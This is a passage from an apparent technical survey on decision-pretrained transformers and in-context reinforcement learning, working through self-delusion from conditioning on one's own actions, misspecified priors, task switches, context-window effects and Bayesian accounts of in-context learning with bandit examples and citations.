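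The agent now pulls the left arm again with probability 0.8, which would raise its belief to $0.64/(0.64+0.04) = 0.941$. If it pulls the right arm instead, the two pulls cancel and its belief returns to 0.5. Its expected belief after the second pull is

$$0.8 \times 0.941 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.853$$

The belief has risen on average, although the agent has learned nothing. If a demonstrator had made both pulls, the second would have been a left pull with probability $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$, and the expected belief would have stayed at $0.68 \times 0.941 + 0.32 \times 0.5 = 0.80$. The martingale property therefore holds for the demonstrators' records but not for the agent's own.

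A network trained to predict the demonstrator's next action, instead of the best action, would pull the left arm with probability 0.68, and its average belief would stay at 0.80. This imitator is still prone to the error. Over many rounds, both it and the DPT become certain of one arm, and each is right only half the time. The DPT settles on the arm it happened to pull first in about 89% of runs, and the imitator does so in 80%.

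### Conditioning and intervening

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this error self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations* and trace it to confusing two kinds of update. In their simplest example, a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box contains a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's records will correctly predict a prize in whichever box the expert opens.

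If the model chooses instead of the expert, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. If it then updates on this choice as it would on the expert's, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1, although the correct probability is still one half.

The location of the prize is a hidden confounder, a common cause of the expert's choice and of what the expert finds. It makes the two agree in the records. When the model chooses without knowing the location, the location no longer influences the choice, so the choice says nothing about it. Causal theory marks such a choice with the operator $\text{do}(a)$, for an intervention. With $\theta$ for the hidden task and $o$ for the outcome, the two updates are

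$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

$$P(\theta \mid \text{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

In the first line, the agent conditions on its action, so both the action and its outcome count as evidence. If it treats the action as an intervention, the factor $P(a \mid \theta)$ drops out and only the outcome counts. Ortega and colleagues show that an agent is doing Thompson sampling if it treats all its past actions as interventions and then samples its next action from the resulting prediction.

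In a compliant context, the factor for the action cancels and the two updates agree, so a standard DPT can condition on its context as an ordinary sequence model does and still behave as a posterior sampler. When the contexts come from demonstrators, a perfectly trained network reproduces the first update exactly. As Ortega and colleagues point out, more data or a larger network therefore won't remove the bias.

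### When rewards correct the error

Real agents usually do see rewards, which may or may not outweigh the false evidence from their actions. Ortega and colleagues simulated a bandit in which the best of five arms gives a reward 75% of the time and the others 25%. Their expert picks the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. They show three runs of 20 rounds for each kind of update. When the agent conditioned on its own actions, it settled on the best arm in one run and on wrong arms in the other two. In one of those two, it pulled the same bad arm 19 times and got five rewards. When the agent treated its actions as interventions, it was pulling mostly the best arm by the end of all three runs.

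Under conditioning, each pull multiplies the odds that the pulled arm is the best, relative to any other arm, by $0.6/0.1 = 6$. A failure to pay out divides these odds by $0.75/0.25 = 3$. A failed pull therefore still doubles the odds, so a run of failures makes the agent more confident in the arm, which is why it persists.

In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) mapped where this happens. They used a similar five-armed bandit and varied how often the expert errs and how often the feedback is misleading, with 100 trials of 2,000 steps. The imitator that conditioned on its actions matched the expert in some settings. In others, it kept pulling an arbitrary arm indefinitely and was right in only a fifth of trials. The boundary between the two outcomes was sharp, so Swamy and colleagues warned that the failure is hard to predict.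 The imitator that treated its actions as interventions matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information.

For two arms, a short calculation gives the boundary. Let the demonstrators pick the worse arm with probability $e$, let the feedback be wrong with probability $o$, with both below one half, and consider an imitator that has become certain of the wrong arm. Each round, its own actions change the log-odds of that arm by an average of

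$$(1-2e)\log\frac{1-e}{e}$$

and the feedback lowers them by the same expression with $o$ in place of $e$. The false belief therefore sustains itself when $e < o$, that is, when the demonstrators made fewer mistakes than the feedback does. Better demonstrators make the problem worse.

A DPT is more vulnerable than the imitator. Once certain, it never tries the other arm, so its actions add the full $\log\frac{1-e}{e}$ each round. If the demonstrators were right 80% of the time, feedback can correct a DPT only if less than about 13% of that feedback is wrong, compared with 20% for the imitator. Vuorio and colleagues similarly expect imitators to have the largest delusions when the expert is deterministic and the environment is noisy.

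The effect also seems to occur outside bandits. Swamy and colleagues trained simulated robots to run at a target speed that the expert knew and the learner had to infer. Behaviour cloning, which copies recorded actions, performed worse with access to the last five time steps than with only the current state, although the extra history should have helped. The performance of DAgger, a method in which the expert labels the situations that the learner itself reaches, did not drop sharply with the same history.

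### Which DPTs are exposed

The best evidence that a DPT can learn to use actions as evidence comes from the original bandit experiments. Lee and colleagues trained a second model, DPT-Exp, on contexts with varying shares of expert pulls. They then tested DPT-Exp and the standard DPT on new fixed contexts that ranged from fully random to fully expert. DPT-Exp performed like a lower-confidence-bound rule, which scores each arm by its average reward minus a margin for uncertainty and picks the arm with the highest score. The standard DPT still performed like Thompson sampling.

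A lower-confidence-bound rule is pessimistic about arms with few pulls. For DPT-Exp, the same pessimism has a Bayesian justification, because an expert would have pulled a good arm often. This is an advantage on fixed contexts that contain expert data, and DPT-Exp did better on them than the standard model. Online, the same pessimism would favour whatever the agent has already been doing. The experiment supports the claim that the network learns to treat frequency as evidence, but Lee and colleagues didn't report an online test of DPT-Exp, so the prediction that it would favour its own past actions remains untested.

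Mixing in random contexts weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. If half the contexts in the two-arm example come from random pulls and half from the demonstrators, the belief in the pulled arm after one pull is 65% instead of 80%. After ten pulls of the same arm, however, it is 99%, because such a repetitive record almost certainly came from a demonstrator.

Training on human demonstrations, expert mixtures or isolated late episodes from trained agents risks teaching a model to treat its own actions as evidence. Random pulls and complete learning histories avoid this risk. In the standard DPT bandit contexts, one arm is often pulled far more than the others, but the trainer chose that arm at random, so how often it was pulled is not evidence of its quality.

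Some recent training methods are exposed to this problem. The 2025 method of Dong and colleagues learns from data collected by behaviour policies that can differ between tasks. If those policies had already adapted to their tasks, their actions reveal the task. Vintix II, which used demonstrators' contexts, is exposed too, so self-confirmation is another possible cause of its weaker exploration in two of its ten domains. Its success in the other eight doesn't rule the problem out. Ortega and colleagues expect the delusion to be negligible where observations quickly reveal the task, which may well be true of many robotics and control problems.

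Poor results after training on expert data can also have a simpler cause. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* reports that methods pretrained with expert demonstrations often perform much worse when the test contexts differ from those in training, and attributes the drop to this mismatch. A network that has rarely seen poor play may not have learned how to respond to it. More varied demonstrations would fix that problem, but they would not stop the network from treating its own actions as a demonstrator's.

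### Remedies

Ortega and colleagues propose a training scheme called counterfactual teaching. The agent predicts what an expert who knows the task would do, then samples its own action from that prediction. The environment responds to the agent's action. The expert reveals what it would have done in the same situation, and the loss depends on the probability the agent gave to that answer. The trainer then discards the expert's answer, so only the agent's action enters the record. Since the agent chose without knowing the task, its actions carry no hidden information, and the network learns not to treat them as evidence. For observations, the scheme trains the network to predict what actually happened.

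The standard DPT recipe already has most of the structure of counterfactual teaching. An informed expert supplies the label, and someone without that knowledge supplies the context. In counterfactual teaching, however, the agent collects the context itself. Training a DPT on its own histories removes this remaining difference.

Counterfactual teaching needs an expert who can answer questions about situations the agent has created. With only a fixed set of demonstrations, training fails as soon as the agent's action differs from the recorded one, because the record doesn't show what would have happened next. The trainer can't switch to another demonstration that starts with the agent's action, since it may come from a different task. Ortega and colleagues leave this problem open and stress that a larger dataset would not solve it.

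Vuorio and colleagues give a partial answer. Their imitator explores the environment and uses the results to train a model that infers the task from transitions alone. It uses this model to infer the task in each demonstration, learns what the expert does in each inferred task, and then uses the same model in deployment. They also prove that demonstrations alone can be enough, but only if there are infinitely many and each visits every state and action infinitely often. The learner can then estimate each demonstration's dynamics directly and leave the expert's choices out of its belief about the task. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that the practical methods developed since 2021 need an interactive demonstrator, a simulator or both.

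Another option is to train on demonstrations first and correct the delusion later with online training. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) argues that this uses data efficiently, because the network can learn the structure of the task from plentiful offline records and then needs relatively little online training. If some contexts still come from experts at deployment, though, the network must also distinguish the expert's actions from its own. Ortega and colleagues recommend using different symbols for an observed action and the same action taken by the agent.

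### Self-confirmation in language models

Writers know things that their text does not mention, so Ortega and colleagues expect language models to have the same confounding. They illustrate it with an imagined fast-food assistant that invents a menu item and keeps returning to that item after the customer corrects the mistake. No published study seems to have isolated this mechanism in a DPT or a language-model agent, but several have measured similar behaviour.

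*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test. Gemma 2 models were given a ten-armed bandit described in words, with a history from a random policy in which the last action was repeated up to 100 times. Since the policy was random, the number of repetitions is no evidence that the action is good. The 2-billion-parameter model still chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, even when its reward was low, and became more certain as the repetitions increased. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time, but it also explored too little, because it favoured the best of the few actions it had tried. Schmied and colleagues attribute the frequency bias to supervised pretraining. The experiment can't show whether the smaller model is inferring that a frequent action must be good or just copying a pattern.

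In other studies, the history a model sees comes from its own choices. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) used two arms with equal payout rates over 100 rounds. The models almost always started with the arm labelled X. With near-deterministic decoding, Gemini 2.5 chose X in an average of 61% of rounds, with a standard deviation of 44 percentage points. The largest possible standard deviation for a share with that average is 49 points, so most runs must have stayed almost entirely with one arm. Humans averaged 49%, with a standard deviation of 18 points.

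A greedy agent that learns only from rewards will also stick with an arm that happened to give high rewards early, so such lock-in does not require self-delusion. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) found that language models trained on bandits picked the best arm either almost always or very rarely within an episode, and attributes this to greediness. An experimenter could distinguish greediness from self-delusion by making one arm's rewards uninformative, since only an agent that treats its own actions as evidence would become more confident from pulling that arm.

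In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) manipulated the history directly in a different kind of task. Models looked up numbers in a dictionary and kept a running total over many turns, and the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors in the history, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models were no more resistant, but models that reason at length before answering were not affected. The history may change the model's estimate of how careful the history's author is, which would be self-confirmation about the author instead of the task. Sinha and colleagues offer a similar hypothesis, that training to predict likely text makes models more likely to err after earlier errors, but they did not measure any belief.

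### Forecasting from exposed contexts

If the training contexts were not compliant, the forecast's log-odds formula needs another term. Write $q_\tau(a \mid D_n)$ for the probability that the collector would choose action $a$ in task $\tau$ after the record $D_n$. For a bandit with tasks A and B,

$$\ell_{n+1} = \ell_n + \log\frac{p_B(r \mid a)}{p_A(r \mid a)} + \log\frac{q_B(a \mid D_n)}{q_A(a \mid D_n)}$$

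The forecaster therefore needs more than a record of which tasks appeared in training and how often. They also need to know which people or policies chose the actions in the pretraining contexts, what information they had that the context leaves out, and how strongly that information influenced their choices.

The new term can make a large difference, as Example 2 shows. Only arm 2's rewards give evidence about the task in that example, and an agent with compliant training contexts eventually favours the true task B in every run, from a prior of 10%. If the contexts instead came from demonstrators who picked the better arm 80% of the time, each pull of arm 1 divides the odds of B by four. The probability of pulling arm 2 therefore falls from 10% to 2.7% after one pull of arm 1 and to 0.7% after two, and in 87% of runs the agent never pulls arm 2.

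An auditor who tests the model on more contexts from the same demonstrators will not find this fault, because the model's inferences are correct on those contexts. The auditor needs contexts with actions chosen without knowledge of the task. In Example 2, the auditor could write contexts with zero, one and two pulls of arm 1 and compare the probability of arm 2 in each. If it stays at 10%, the agent is correctly ignoring its own choices. If it falls, the change in log-odds per pull estimates the missing term, which the auditor can then include in the forecast without having seen the training data.

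## Unfamiliar tasks, changing tasks and long contexts

The forecasts so far assume that the agent faces a task from its pretraining distribution, that the task stays the same, and that the agent can read its whole record. Any of these assumptions can fail in deployment. In some cases the agent performs worse but still behaves as forecast, while in others the forecast is wrong too.

### Tasks missing from the prior

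A prior is misspecified if it gives the true task no probability. Bayes' rule still produces a posterior in that case, because it only compares the tasks in the prior with each other. Suppose that rewards really come from a distribution $p^\star$, which belongs to neither task A nor task B. Each observation then changes the log-odds of B by an average of

$$\mathbb{E}_{p^\star}\!\left[\log\frac{p_B(r)}{p_A(r)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(p^\star\,\|\,p_A) - \mathrm{KL}(p^\star\,\|\,p_B)$$

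This is positive if B is closer to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. The changes add up, so the agent eventually becomes certain of B, even though B is false. Berk proved the general result in 1966. As *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) states it, the posterior concentrates on the closest candidates as data accumulate, provided the data are exogenous, meaning the agent does not influence them.

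An agent that chooses its own actions does influence its data, and then there may be no single closest task.

*Example 3.* As in Example 1, the prior puts 90% on task A, where arm 1 pays out 70% of the time and arm 2 pays out 30%, and 10% on task B, where the rates are reversed. The true rates are 60% for arm 1 and 65% for arm 2.

Arm 1's true rate is closer to A's prediction, so each pull of arm 1 lowers the log-odds of B by an average of 0.169. Arm 2's true rate is closer to B's prediction, so each pull of arm 2 raises the log-odds by an average of 0.254. If someone else collects the data and pulls both arms equally often, the log-odds rise by an average of 0.042 per pull, and the belief settles on B. If they pull arm 2 less than 40% of the time, the belief settles on A.

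A posterior sampler pulls arm 2 with probability $b$, its belief in B, so the average change per round is

$$0.254\,b - 0.169\,(1-b)$$

This is negative when $b$ is below 0.4 and positive when it is above. An agent that starts at $b = 0.1$ therefore tends to drift towards A, so it pulls arm 1 more often and gets more evidence for A. If we treat the log-odds as a random walk, 73% of runs end up pulling arm 1 permanently and losing 0.05 in expected reward per round. The other 27% happen to get early evidence against A and settle on arm 2.

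Here the prior affects where the agent ends up, whereas in Example 1 a lower prior on the true task only delayed the switch. An even prior would raise the share of runs that settle on arm 2 from 27% to 62%. The agent's predictions are also wrong in the long run, since they imply that only 10% of runs should end with the agent nearly certain of B.

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define the resting points of such a process. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, the agent's behaviour is optimal given its belief, and its belief best fits the data that behaviour generates. Example 3 has two equilibria in which the agent settles on one arm. In one it believes A and pulls arm 1, and in the other it believes B and pulls arm 2. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which the agent pulls arm 2 in 40% of rounds. A and B then fit the data equally well, and an even belief between them makes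 both arms look equally good. A posterior sampler doesn't settle there, because its belief tends to move away from the 40% mark on either side. *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (2021) describes a key finding of this literature, that a misspecified learner's behaviour can stabilise only at one of these equilibria.

Behaviour may never stabilise. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) classifies what Thompson sampling does with two arms and two candidate models that disagree about which arm is better. The proofs use normally distributed rewards, but the classification depends on which model each arm's rewards favour on average, so changing the true rates in Example 3 can illustrate it.

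| True payout rates (arm 1, arm 2) | Evidence from arm 1 favours | Evidence from arm 2 favours | Regime | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 65% | A | B | Self-confirming | Settles on one arm, at random |
| 40%, 65% | B | B | Uniform dominance | Settles on arm 2 |
| 40%, 35% | B | A | Self-defeating | Switches back and forth forever |

In the last row, both arms give less reward than the agent expects from its preferred arm. Whenever it leans towards one task, the arm it pulls provides evidence for the other. Its belief keeps fluctuating however much data it has, and in the long run it pulls arm 2 exactly 40% of the time, because only that share makes the average change in the log-odds zero. Dai and colleagues also find that, under some symmetry assumptions, beliefs are less likely to keep fluctuating over the whole set of models as the set grows, so an agent with many candidate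 tasks should usually narrow its belief to one or a few. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2025), an earlier version of the work, simulates a Thompson sampler whose belief moves away from the true parameter towards a false one. The sampler's average regret per round then stays constant instead of falling.

A prior can do similar damage by giving the truth a tiny probability instead of none. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) describes a bandit with safe arms, which are known to give a reward half the time, and risky arms, some of which give a reward 75% of the time. The agent's prior probability that each risky arm is good is only $1/T^2$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. With five risky arms and 1,000 rounds, the chance that the agent ever tries one is at most 0.5%, so it will almost certainly lose a quarter of a unit of reward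 per round whenever a good arm exists. In Example 1, a tenfold error in the prior meant only about seven extra pulls, but there every arm gave evidence about the task. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) notes more generally that Thompson sampling can be very sensitive to a prior that underrates the best action, because the agent may explore that action too little to correct the prior.

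#### Does a richer prior repair the forecast?

Misspecification harms the agent more than it harms the forecast. A forecaster can simulate rewards from whatever environment they think the agent is in, even if it isn't one of the agent's candidate tasks. Someone who knows that the true rates are 60% and 65%, and that the agent considers only A and B, can calculate the 73% figure in advance.

So the forecaster needs a wide range of candidate *environments* and an accurate model of the agent's narrow prior. Widening the modelled prior would make the forecast worse. A forecaster who assumed the agent could learn any pair of payout rates would predict that it eventually finds arm 2, and would be wrong in 73% of runs.

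Retraining the agent on a wider range of tasks, where each arm's rate can be anything between 0 and 1 independently of the other's, lets it learn both rates correctly. But it learns more slowly, because it can no longer rely on there being only two possibilities. The gap between 60% and 65% equals two standard errors only after about 750 pulls of each arm.

These calculations describe an ideal DPT, and a trained network is less likely to be close to ideal under misspecification. For example, a context with 50 pulls of each arm and payouts at the true rates is about 20,000 times less probable under B than under the true rates, and more than a million times less probable under A. The training data for a network trained only on A and B will include few such contexts, if any, so training gives little assurance that the network follows Bayes' rule on them.

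### Tests of DPTs outside their training distribution

Lee and colleagues trained their basic bandit model only on normally distributed rewards with a noise level of 0.3, then tested it with other noise levels and with Bernoulli rewards. It was about as robust as Thompson sampling to the changes in noise, and it performed well on Bernoulli bandits both offline and online.

Berk's result helps explain why these tests were fairly easy. An agent that assumes normal rewards with a fixed noise level finds the closest fit when its estimate of an arm's mean equals the true mean, whatever the true reward distribution. The closest task in its prior therefore has the correct best arm, unlike in Example 3. The agent's confidence is still wrong. After $N$ pulls of an arm, its uncertainty about the mean is $0.3/\sqrt{N}$, but if the real noise is 0.6, the arm's average reward varies by twice as much.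 The agent will sometimes abandon a good arm after a few unlucky rewards and return to it more slowly than it should.

Yang and Chen (2025), in *In-Context Curiosity*, found a clearer decline. They trained DPTs on Gaussian bandits and raised the variance of the rewards at test time. Average regret rose with the variance, whether the models were trained on exploratory data or on long records biased towards expert choices. Some of this rise is unavoidable, since noisier rewards give any learner less information.

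To reduce it, Yang and Chen added a second network that predicts each arm's mean reward, and trained the DPT to favour arms for which this prediction is inaccurate. Regret then rose more slowly, especially for the models trained on biased data. The advantage shrank as the variance increased further, until the two methods had similar regret. Yang and Chen do not consider the method a complete solution, and call explicit modelling of posterior uncertainty the principled approach.

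In Dark Room (Permuted), a version of the grid world by Lee and colleagues, the goal stays in one corner but the effects of the five actions are shuffled, so "left" might move the agent up. The researchers held out 20 of the permutations for testing. From 100 random steps, the model inferred the optimal policy for all 20 and scored 83, the maximum. Online, it became nearly optimal within one episode.

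Good results on held-out tasks support the method but make the agent's behaviour harder to forecast. An exact posterior sampler whose prior contained only the training permutations would give every held-out permutation a probability of zero. The same applies to the held-out goals in the original Dark Room, where Lee and colleagues found little difference between scores on training goals and on new ones. These networks must have learned something broader than the list of training tasks, such as "the goal can be on any square". A forecaster who used the list as the prior would wrongly predict that the agent never deliberately goes to a held-out square.

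Lee and colleagues built a version of Dark Room with three possible tasks and pretrained a model on expert demonstrations of only two. When they gave the model demonstrations of those two tasks and evaluated it on the third, it combined parts of the demonstrated paths into a route to the new goal. Read strictly, the theory makes no prediction here, because the third task has no prior probability. The relevant prior for forecasting is therefore the one the network acts on, and the training data provide only a first estimate of it.

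### Tasks that change

A standard DPT trains on contexts that each come from a single task. Its ideal version therefore treats the task as fixed and gives old observations the same weight as recent ones.

The agent from Example 1 has a prior of 10% on B, so its log-odds of B start at −2.20. If it spends 20 rounds in task A, they fall by an average of 0.339 per pull, to about −8.97. If the task then switches to B, they rise at the same rate. Returning to even odds takes $8.97/0.339 \approx 26.5$ pulls, compared with 6.5 if the task had been B from the start. The agent needs one round in B to cancel each round in A, so after 200 rounds in A the recovery would take 206.5 pulls.

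Recovery can be far slower if the agent's choices limit its evidence. At log-odds of −8.97, the agent gives B a probability of about 0.013%. In Example 1, both arms are informative, so the agent is delayed only until the new evidence offsets the old. In Example 2, only arm 2 gives evidence about the task, and an agent with the same belief would wait almost 8,000 rounds on average before first pulling it.

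The architecture of many DPTs makes it hard to avoid assuming a fixed task. Like the original DPT, Vintix II receives no position information, and Polubarov and colleagues shuffled the interactions within each training context. This is sensible for a fixed task, but it means that training doesn't encourage the network to give recent rewards more weight.

#### Failure modes and proposed tests

*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys agents that have to adapt to changing tasks without updating their weights. It describes the problem as one of validity, meaning the agent has to work out which parts of its context still describe its current environment. Three of the failure modes it lists correspond closely to errors in a task belief.

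*Context inertia* is slow adaptation because a long record of the old task outweighs new evidence. The calculation above predicts it for an ideal DPT. Run and Ding propose testing for it by varying the amount of old context while keeping the new evidence the same. For Example 1, the posterior-sampling view predicts that each additional round of old context should delay recovery by one round.

*Mode collapse* means that the agent responds to several different situations with one familiar behaviour. This would happen if the agent's prior lacked some of those situations, because the agent would treat each missing one as the most similar task in its prior. The proposed test measures performance separately in each situation and tabulates the agent's behaviour in each.

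*Over-forgetting* is the opposite of inertia. The agent discards old evidence, so it has to relearn an earlier task from scratch when that task returns. An experimenter can detect this by bringing back an old task and measuring how long the agent takes to recover.

Run and Ding argue that a convincing evaluation needs both a case in which the agent should discard old context and one in which it should reuse it. An agent that looks only at recent events would appear to adapt well if tested only on the first case, as would an agent that never forgets if tested only on the second. They also recommend comparing several contexts under the same schedule of changes, including the full history, only recent interactions, and a history cut at the change by someone who knows when it happened.

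The survey recommends several measures besides average reward, because an average can hide poor performance just after a change. In the example, the agent mostly pulls the wrong arm for about 26 rounds and loses about ten units of reward, but averaged over 1,000 rounds the loss is only about 0.01 per round. *Recovery time* is the number of steps until the agent reaches a chosen fraction of the performance of an agent that knows the current task. *Dynamic regret* is the total reward lost relative to that informed agent. *Stale-context sensitivity* is how much adding outdated interactions to a valid context lowers performance.

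Few measurements support this framework. Run and Ding give a mechanism, a symptom and a test for each failure mode, but no effect size. They note that many existing evaluations check only whether an agent can handle new tasks or improves with longer contexts, and that neither result shows it can recover from a change. As a proof of concept, they cite an experiment in which small transformers tuned with reinforcement learning adapted to changing grid worlds. The figure of 26.5 pulls is thus a prediction about an ideal DPT and still needs to be tested on a trained one.

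#### A prior that includes switches

For changing tasks, a richer prior can help the agent a great deal. Suppose the trainer lets the task switch between A and B with a probability of 1% per round and always labels the context with the best action for the *current* task. The network also needs to know the order of the interactions. The ideal agent then adjusts its belief between observations to allow for a possible switch:

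$$b \;\to\; 0.98\,b + 0.01$$

This adjustment hardly matters when the agent is unsure, but it stops the belief from becoming extreme. During a long stay in A, the odds of B level off at about 1 to 40 if every pull contributes the average amount of evidence. Under the same approximation, the odds become even about 8.5 pulls after a switch to B, whether A lasted 20 rounds or 200.

The drawback is that the agent never fully settles on one arm. Before any pull, the probability it assigns to one task can't exceed 98.3%, so it pulls the worse arm in at least 1.7% of rounds even if the task never changes again. The kind of change in training also has to match the kind in deployment. If every switch in training led to an entirely new task, remembering old tasks doesn't help the ideal agent, so it will forget too much when tasks return in deployment.

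Run and Ding suggest checking whether the training data contains cases where once-useful context becomes misleading, and whether the training signal rewards the model for changing its behaviour. The standard DPT recipe fails this check because each context has only one task. A forecaster should therefore use the switching rule only for agents trained on switches. For a standard DPT, the rule would predict recovery in 8.5 pulls when the ideal agent needs 26.5.

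If the prior includes task switches, the agent expects its belief about the current task to drift back towards 50%, with the expected distance from 50% halving about every 34 rounds. Its action probabilities are therefore not a martingale, even though it follows Bayes' rule exactly. A failed martingale test is then not enough to show that the agent isn't Bayesian. An auditor can forecast the drift from the agent's prior and present belief alone.

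### Contexts longer than in training

If the task stays the same, an ideal posterior sampler benefits from every additional observation, and Bayes' rule applies at any context length. A trained network has learned to match that rule only at the lengths it saw in training, because the training loss doesn't measure its predictions on longer contexts.

Lee and colleagues trained DPTs on contexts of up to 500 interactions for the basic bandits, 200 for the linear bandits and 100 for Dark Room. Their online test of the basic bandits lasted 500 steps, so the model never exceeded the context length used in training. But in Dark Room they ran the agent for 40 episodes of 100 steps (4,000 steps). Their published algorithm adds every episode to the context, with no rule for dropping any, so it is unclear whether the network received contexts 40 times longer than in training or only part of its experience.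 We therefore can't treat the good Dark Room results as evidence that DPTs handle long contexts.

One plausible failure is that the network's confidence stops growing as evidence accumulates. A transformer's attention combines information from other positions by taking weighted averages. An average of an arm's rewards is a good estimate of the arm's mean at any context length, but it doesn't show how many rewards went into it. The network has to compute the count in some other way, and it may not do so correctly for counts that did not occur in training.

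Suppose a model pulls each arm of a five-armed bandit equally often, two arms' means differ by 0.03, and the observed averages match the true means. The ideal sampler ranks the worse of the two arms higher in 24% of draws after 500 steps, but in only 2% after 4,000. If the network never became more confident than the ideal sampler is after 500 steps, its figure would stay at 24%. A forecaster extrapolating from Bayes' rule would then wrongly expect the exploration to fade.

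Longer contexts can also cause a network to underuse evidence that is still in its context. According to language-model studies cited by Run and Ding, a longer prompt can make in-context learning worse if the useful examples are far from the question or among irrelevant ones. Some of the log-odds terms in the network's belief would then count for less than they should.

A richer prior over tasks doesn't help with any of this, because the prior isn't the cause. The trainer can include longer contexts in training. An auditor who can't retrain the model has to test it at the longer lengths, for example by checking whether the action probabilities for a known task keep sharpening at the rate Bayes' rule predicts.

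### Evidence that leaves the window

Polubarov and colleagues' Vintix II keeps only its most recent interactions, in a window of 4,096 positions. This window holds about 40 episodes of the robot-arm tasks in Meta-World, but fewer than six in two of the building-control domains, where episodes average about 730 steps. The published scores don't separate the effect of dropping old interactions from everything else that affects performance.

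Once the context window is full, older terms drop out of a posterior sampler's log-odds, so its belief stops sharpening. In Example 1, with B as the true task and a window of ten pulls, the average probability of pulling arm 2 levels off at 66%, whereas with full memory it approaches 100%.

A short window helps after a change of task because it removes the old evidence. The table compares three versions of the agent from Example 1 after a switch from A to B. The recovery times assume that each pull contributes the average amount of evidence.

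| Agent | Pulls to even odds after 20 rounds in A | After 200 rounds in A | Belief in B if B then lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed task, full memory | 26.5 | 206.5 | Approaches 100% |
| Fixed task, window of 10 | 8.2 | 8.2 | 66% on average |
| 1% chance of a switch per round, full memory | 8.5 | 8.5 | At most 98.3% |

The last two agents recover about equally fast, but the one that expects switches can become much more certain between switches. It discounts old evidence mainly when new evidence contradicts it, whereas a window discards old evidence even if nothing has changed.

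For an auditor, the most important effect may be on actions that the agent has learned to avoid. In Example 2, suppose that A is the true task, so arm 2 is the worse arm. An agent with full memory tries arm 2 less and less often as it sees the arm fail. With a window, those failures eventually drop out. Once the agent has gone a whole window without pulling arm 2, its belief returns to the prior of 10%, and it will try the arm again within about ten rounds on average. Similarly, if an agent learned from a few bad outcomes to avoid an action that its operator considers harmful, it may take that action again each time those outcomes leave the window. A test shorter than the window would not reveal this.

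The agent's remaining actions still partly reflect the lost evidence, since that evidence led it to avoid arm 2. A DPT trained on compliant contexts ignores this information because it doesn't treat actions as evidence. A model trained on demonstrators' contexts would use it and might keep avoiding the arm, but treating its own actions as evidence also puts it at risk of self-confirmation.

Here the forecaster needs only the length of the window and the rule for dropping interactions, not a richer prior. This information makes some drift unusually easy to predict. If the oldest part of the context contains most of the evidence for B, the agent will probably become less likely to act on B as that part drops out, and an auditor can tell from the record when this will begin.

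## Bayesian accounts of in-context learning and ways to read out a belief

A forecaster who predicts an agent's behaviour from its task posterior needs to know the prior that the network acts on, which can be broader than its list of training tasks. Research on in-context learning, including in-context reinforcement learning, helps to find that prior. Most of the theory concerns networks that predict the next item in a sequence and take no actions. These networks can't cut themselves off from evidence through their actions, as a DPT used online can, so the theory covers an easier case.

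### Hidden concepts and chosen priors

Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues proposed in 2021, in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, that a language model learns from a prompt by inferring a hidden concept. In their model, each pretraining document comes from one concept, and pretraining teaches the network how common each concept is. A prompt with several English words and their French translations is then evidence for the concept "English to French", and the model continues as documents with that concept would:

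$$P(\text{next} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_c P(c \mid \text{prompt})\, P(\text{next} \mid \text{prompt}, c)$$

This is the DPT's sum over tasks, with the next word in place of the optimal action. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, note that the guarantees are asymptotic and apply to documents generated by a hidden Markov model, a process whose visible symbols depend on an unseen state that changes at random. Nobody can list the concepts behind real text or say how common they are, so the account explains in-context learning but doesn't provide a prior that a forecaster could use.

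Müller and colleagues introduced prior-data fitted networks in 2022. The trainer chooses a prior, generates artificial datasets from it, and trains a transformer to predict missing values in them. The network then approximates, in a single pass, the predictions of a Bayesian with that prior. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) describes one such network, TabPFN, as the state of the art on small tables of real data. A DPT is trained in a similar way, but its labels are optimal actions instead of outcomes.

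### The Bayes gap and the posterior variance

Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, separate the error of an imperfect network from the error that even an ideal one would make. Their network reads examples of a hidden function $f$, each an input with a noisy output, and predicts $f(x)$ for a new input. Let $M$ be its prediction and $M_{\text{Bayes}}$ the posterior mean of $f(x)$. Then the expected squared error for a given context is

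$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-M)^2 \mid \text{context}\big] = (M - M_{\text{Bayes}})^2 + \mathrm{Var}\big(f(x) \mid \text{context}\big)$$

The cross term vanishes because $M_{\text{Bayes}}$ is by definition the average of $f(x)$ given the context. Averaged over contexts, the first term is the *Bayes gap* and the second is the *posterior variance*. Cross-entropy splits in the same way. More training can shrink only the gap, and shrinking the variance requires more context.

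With $N$ training prompts of $p$ examples each, Wakayama and Suzuki bound the expected gap, up to constants and logarithms, by

$$m^{-2\alpha/d} + \frac{m}{pN} + \frac{1}{N}$$

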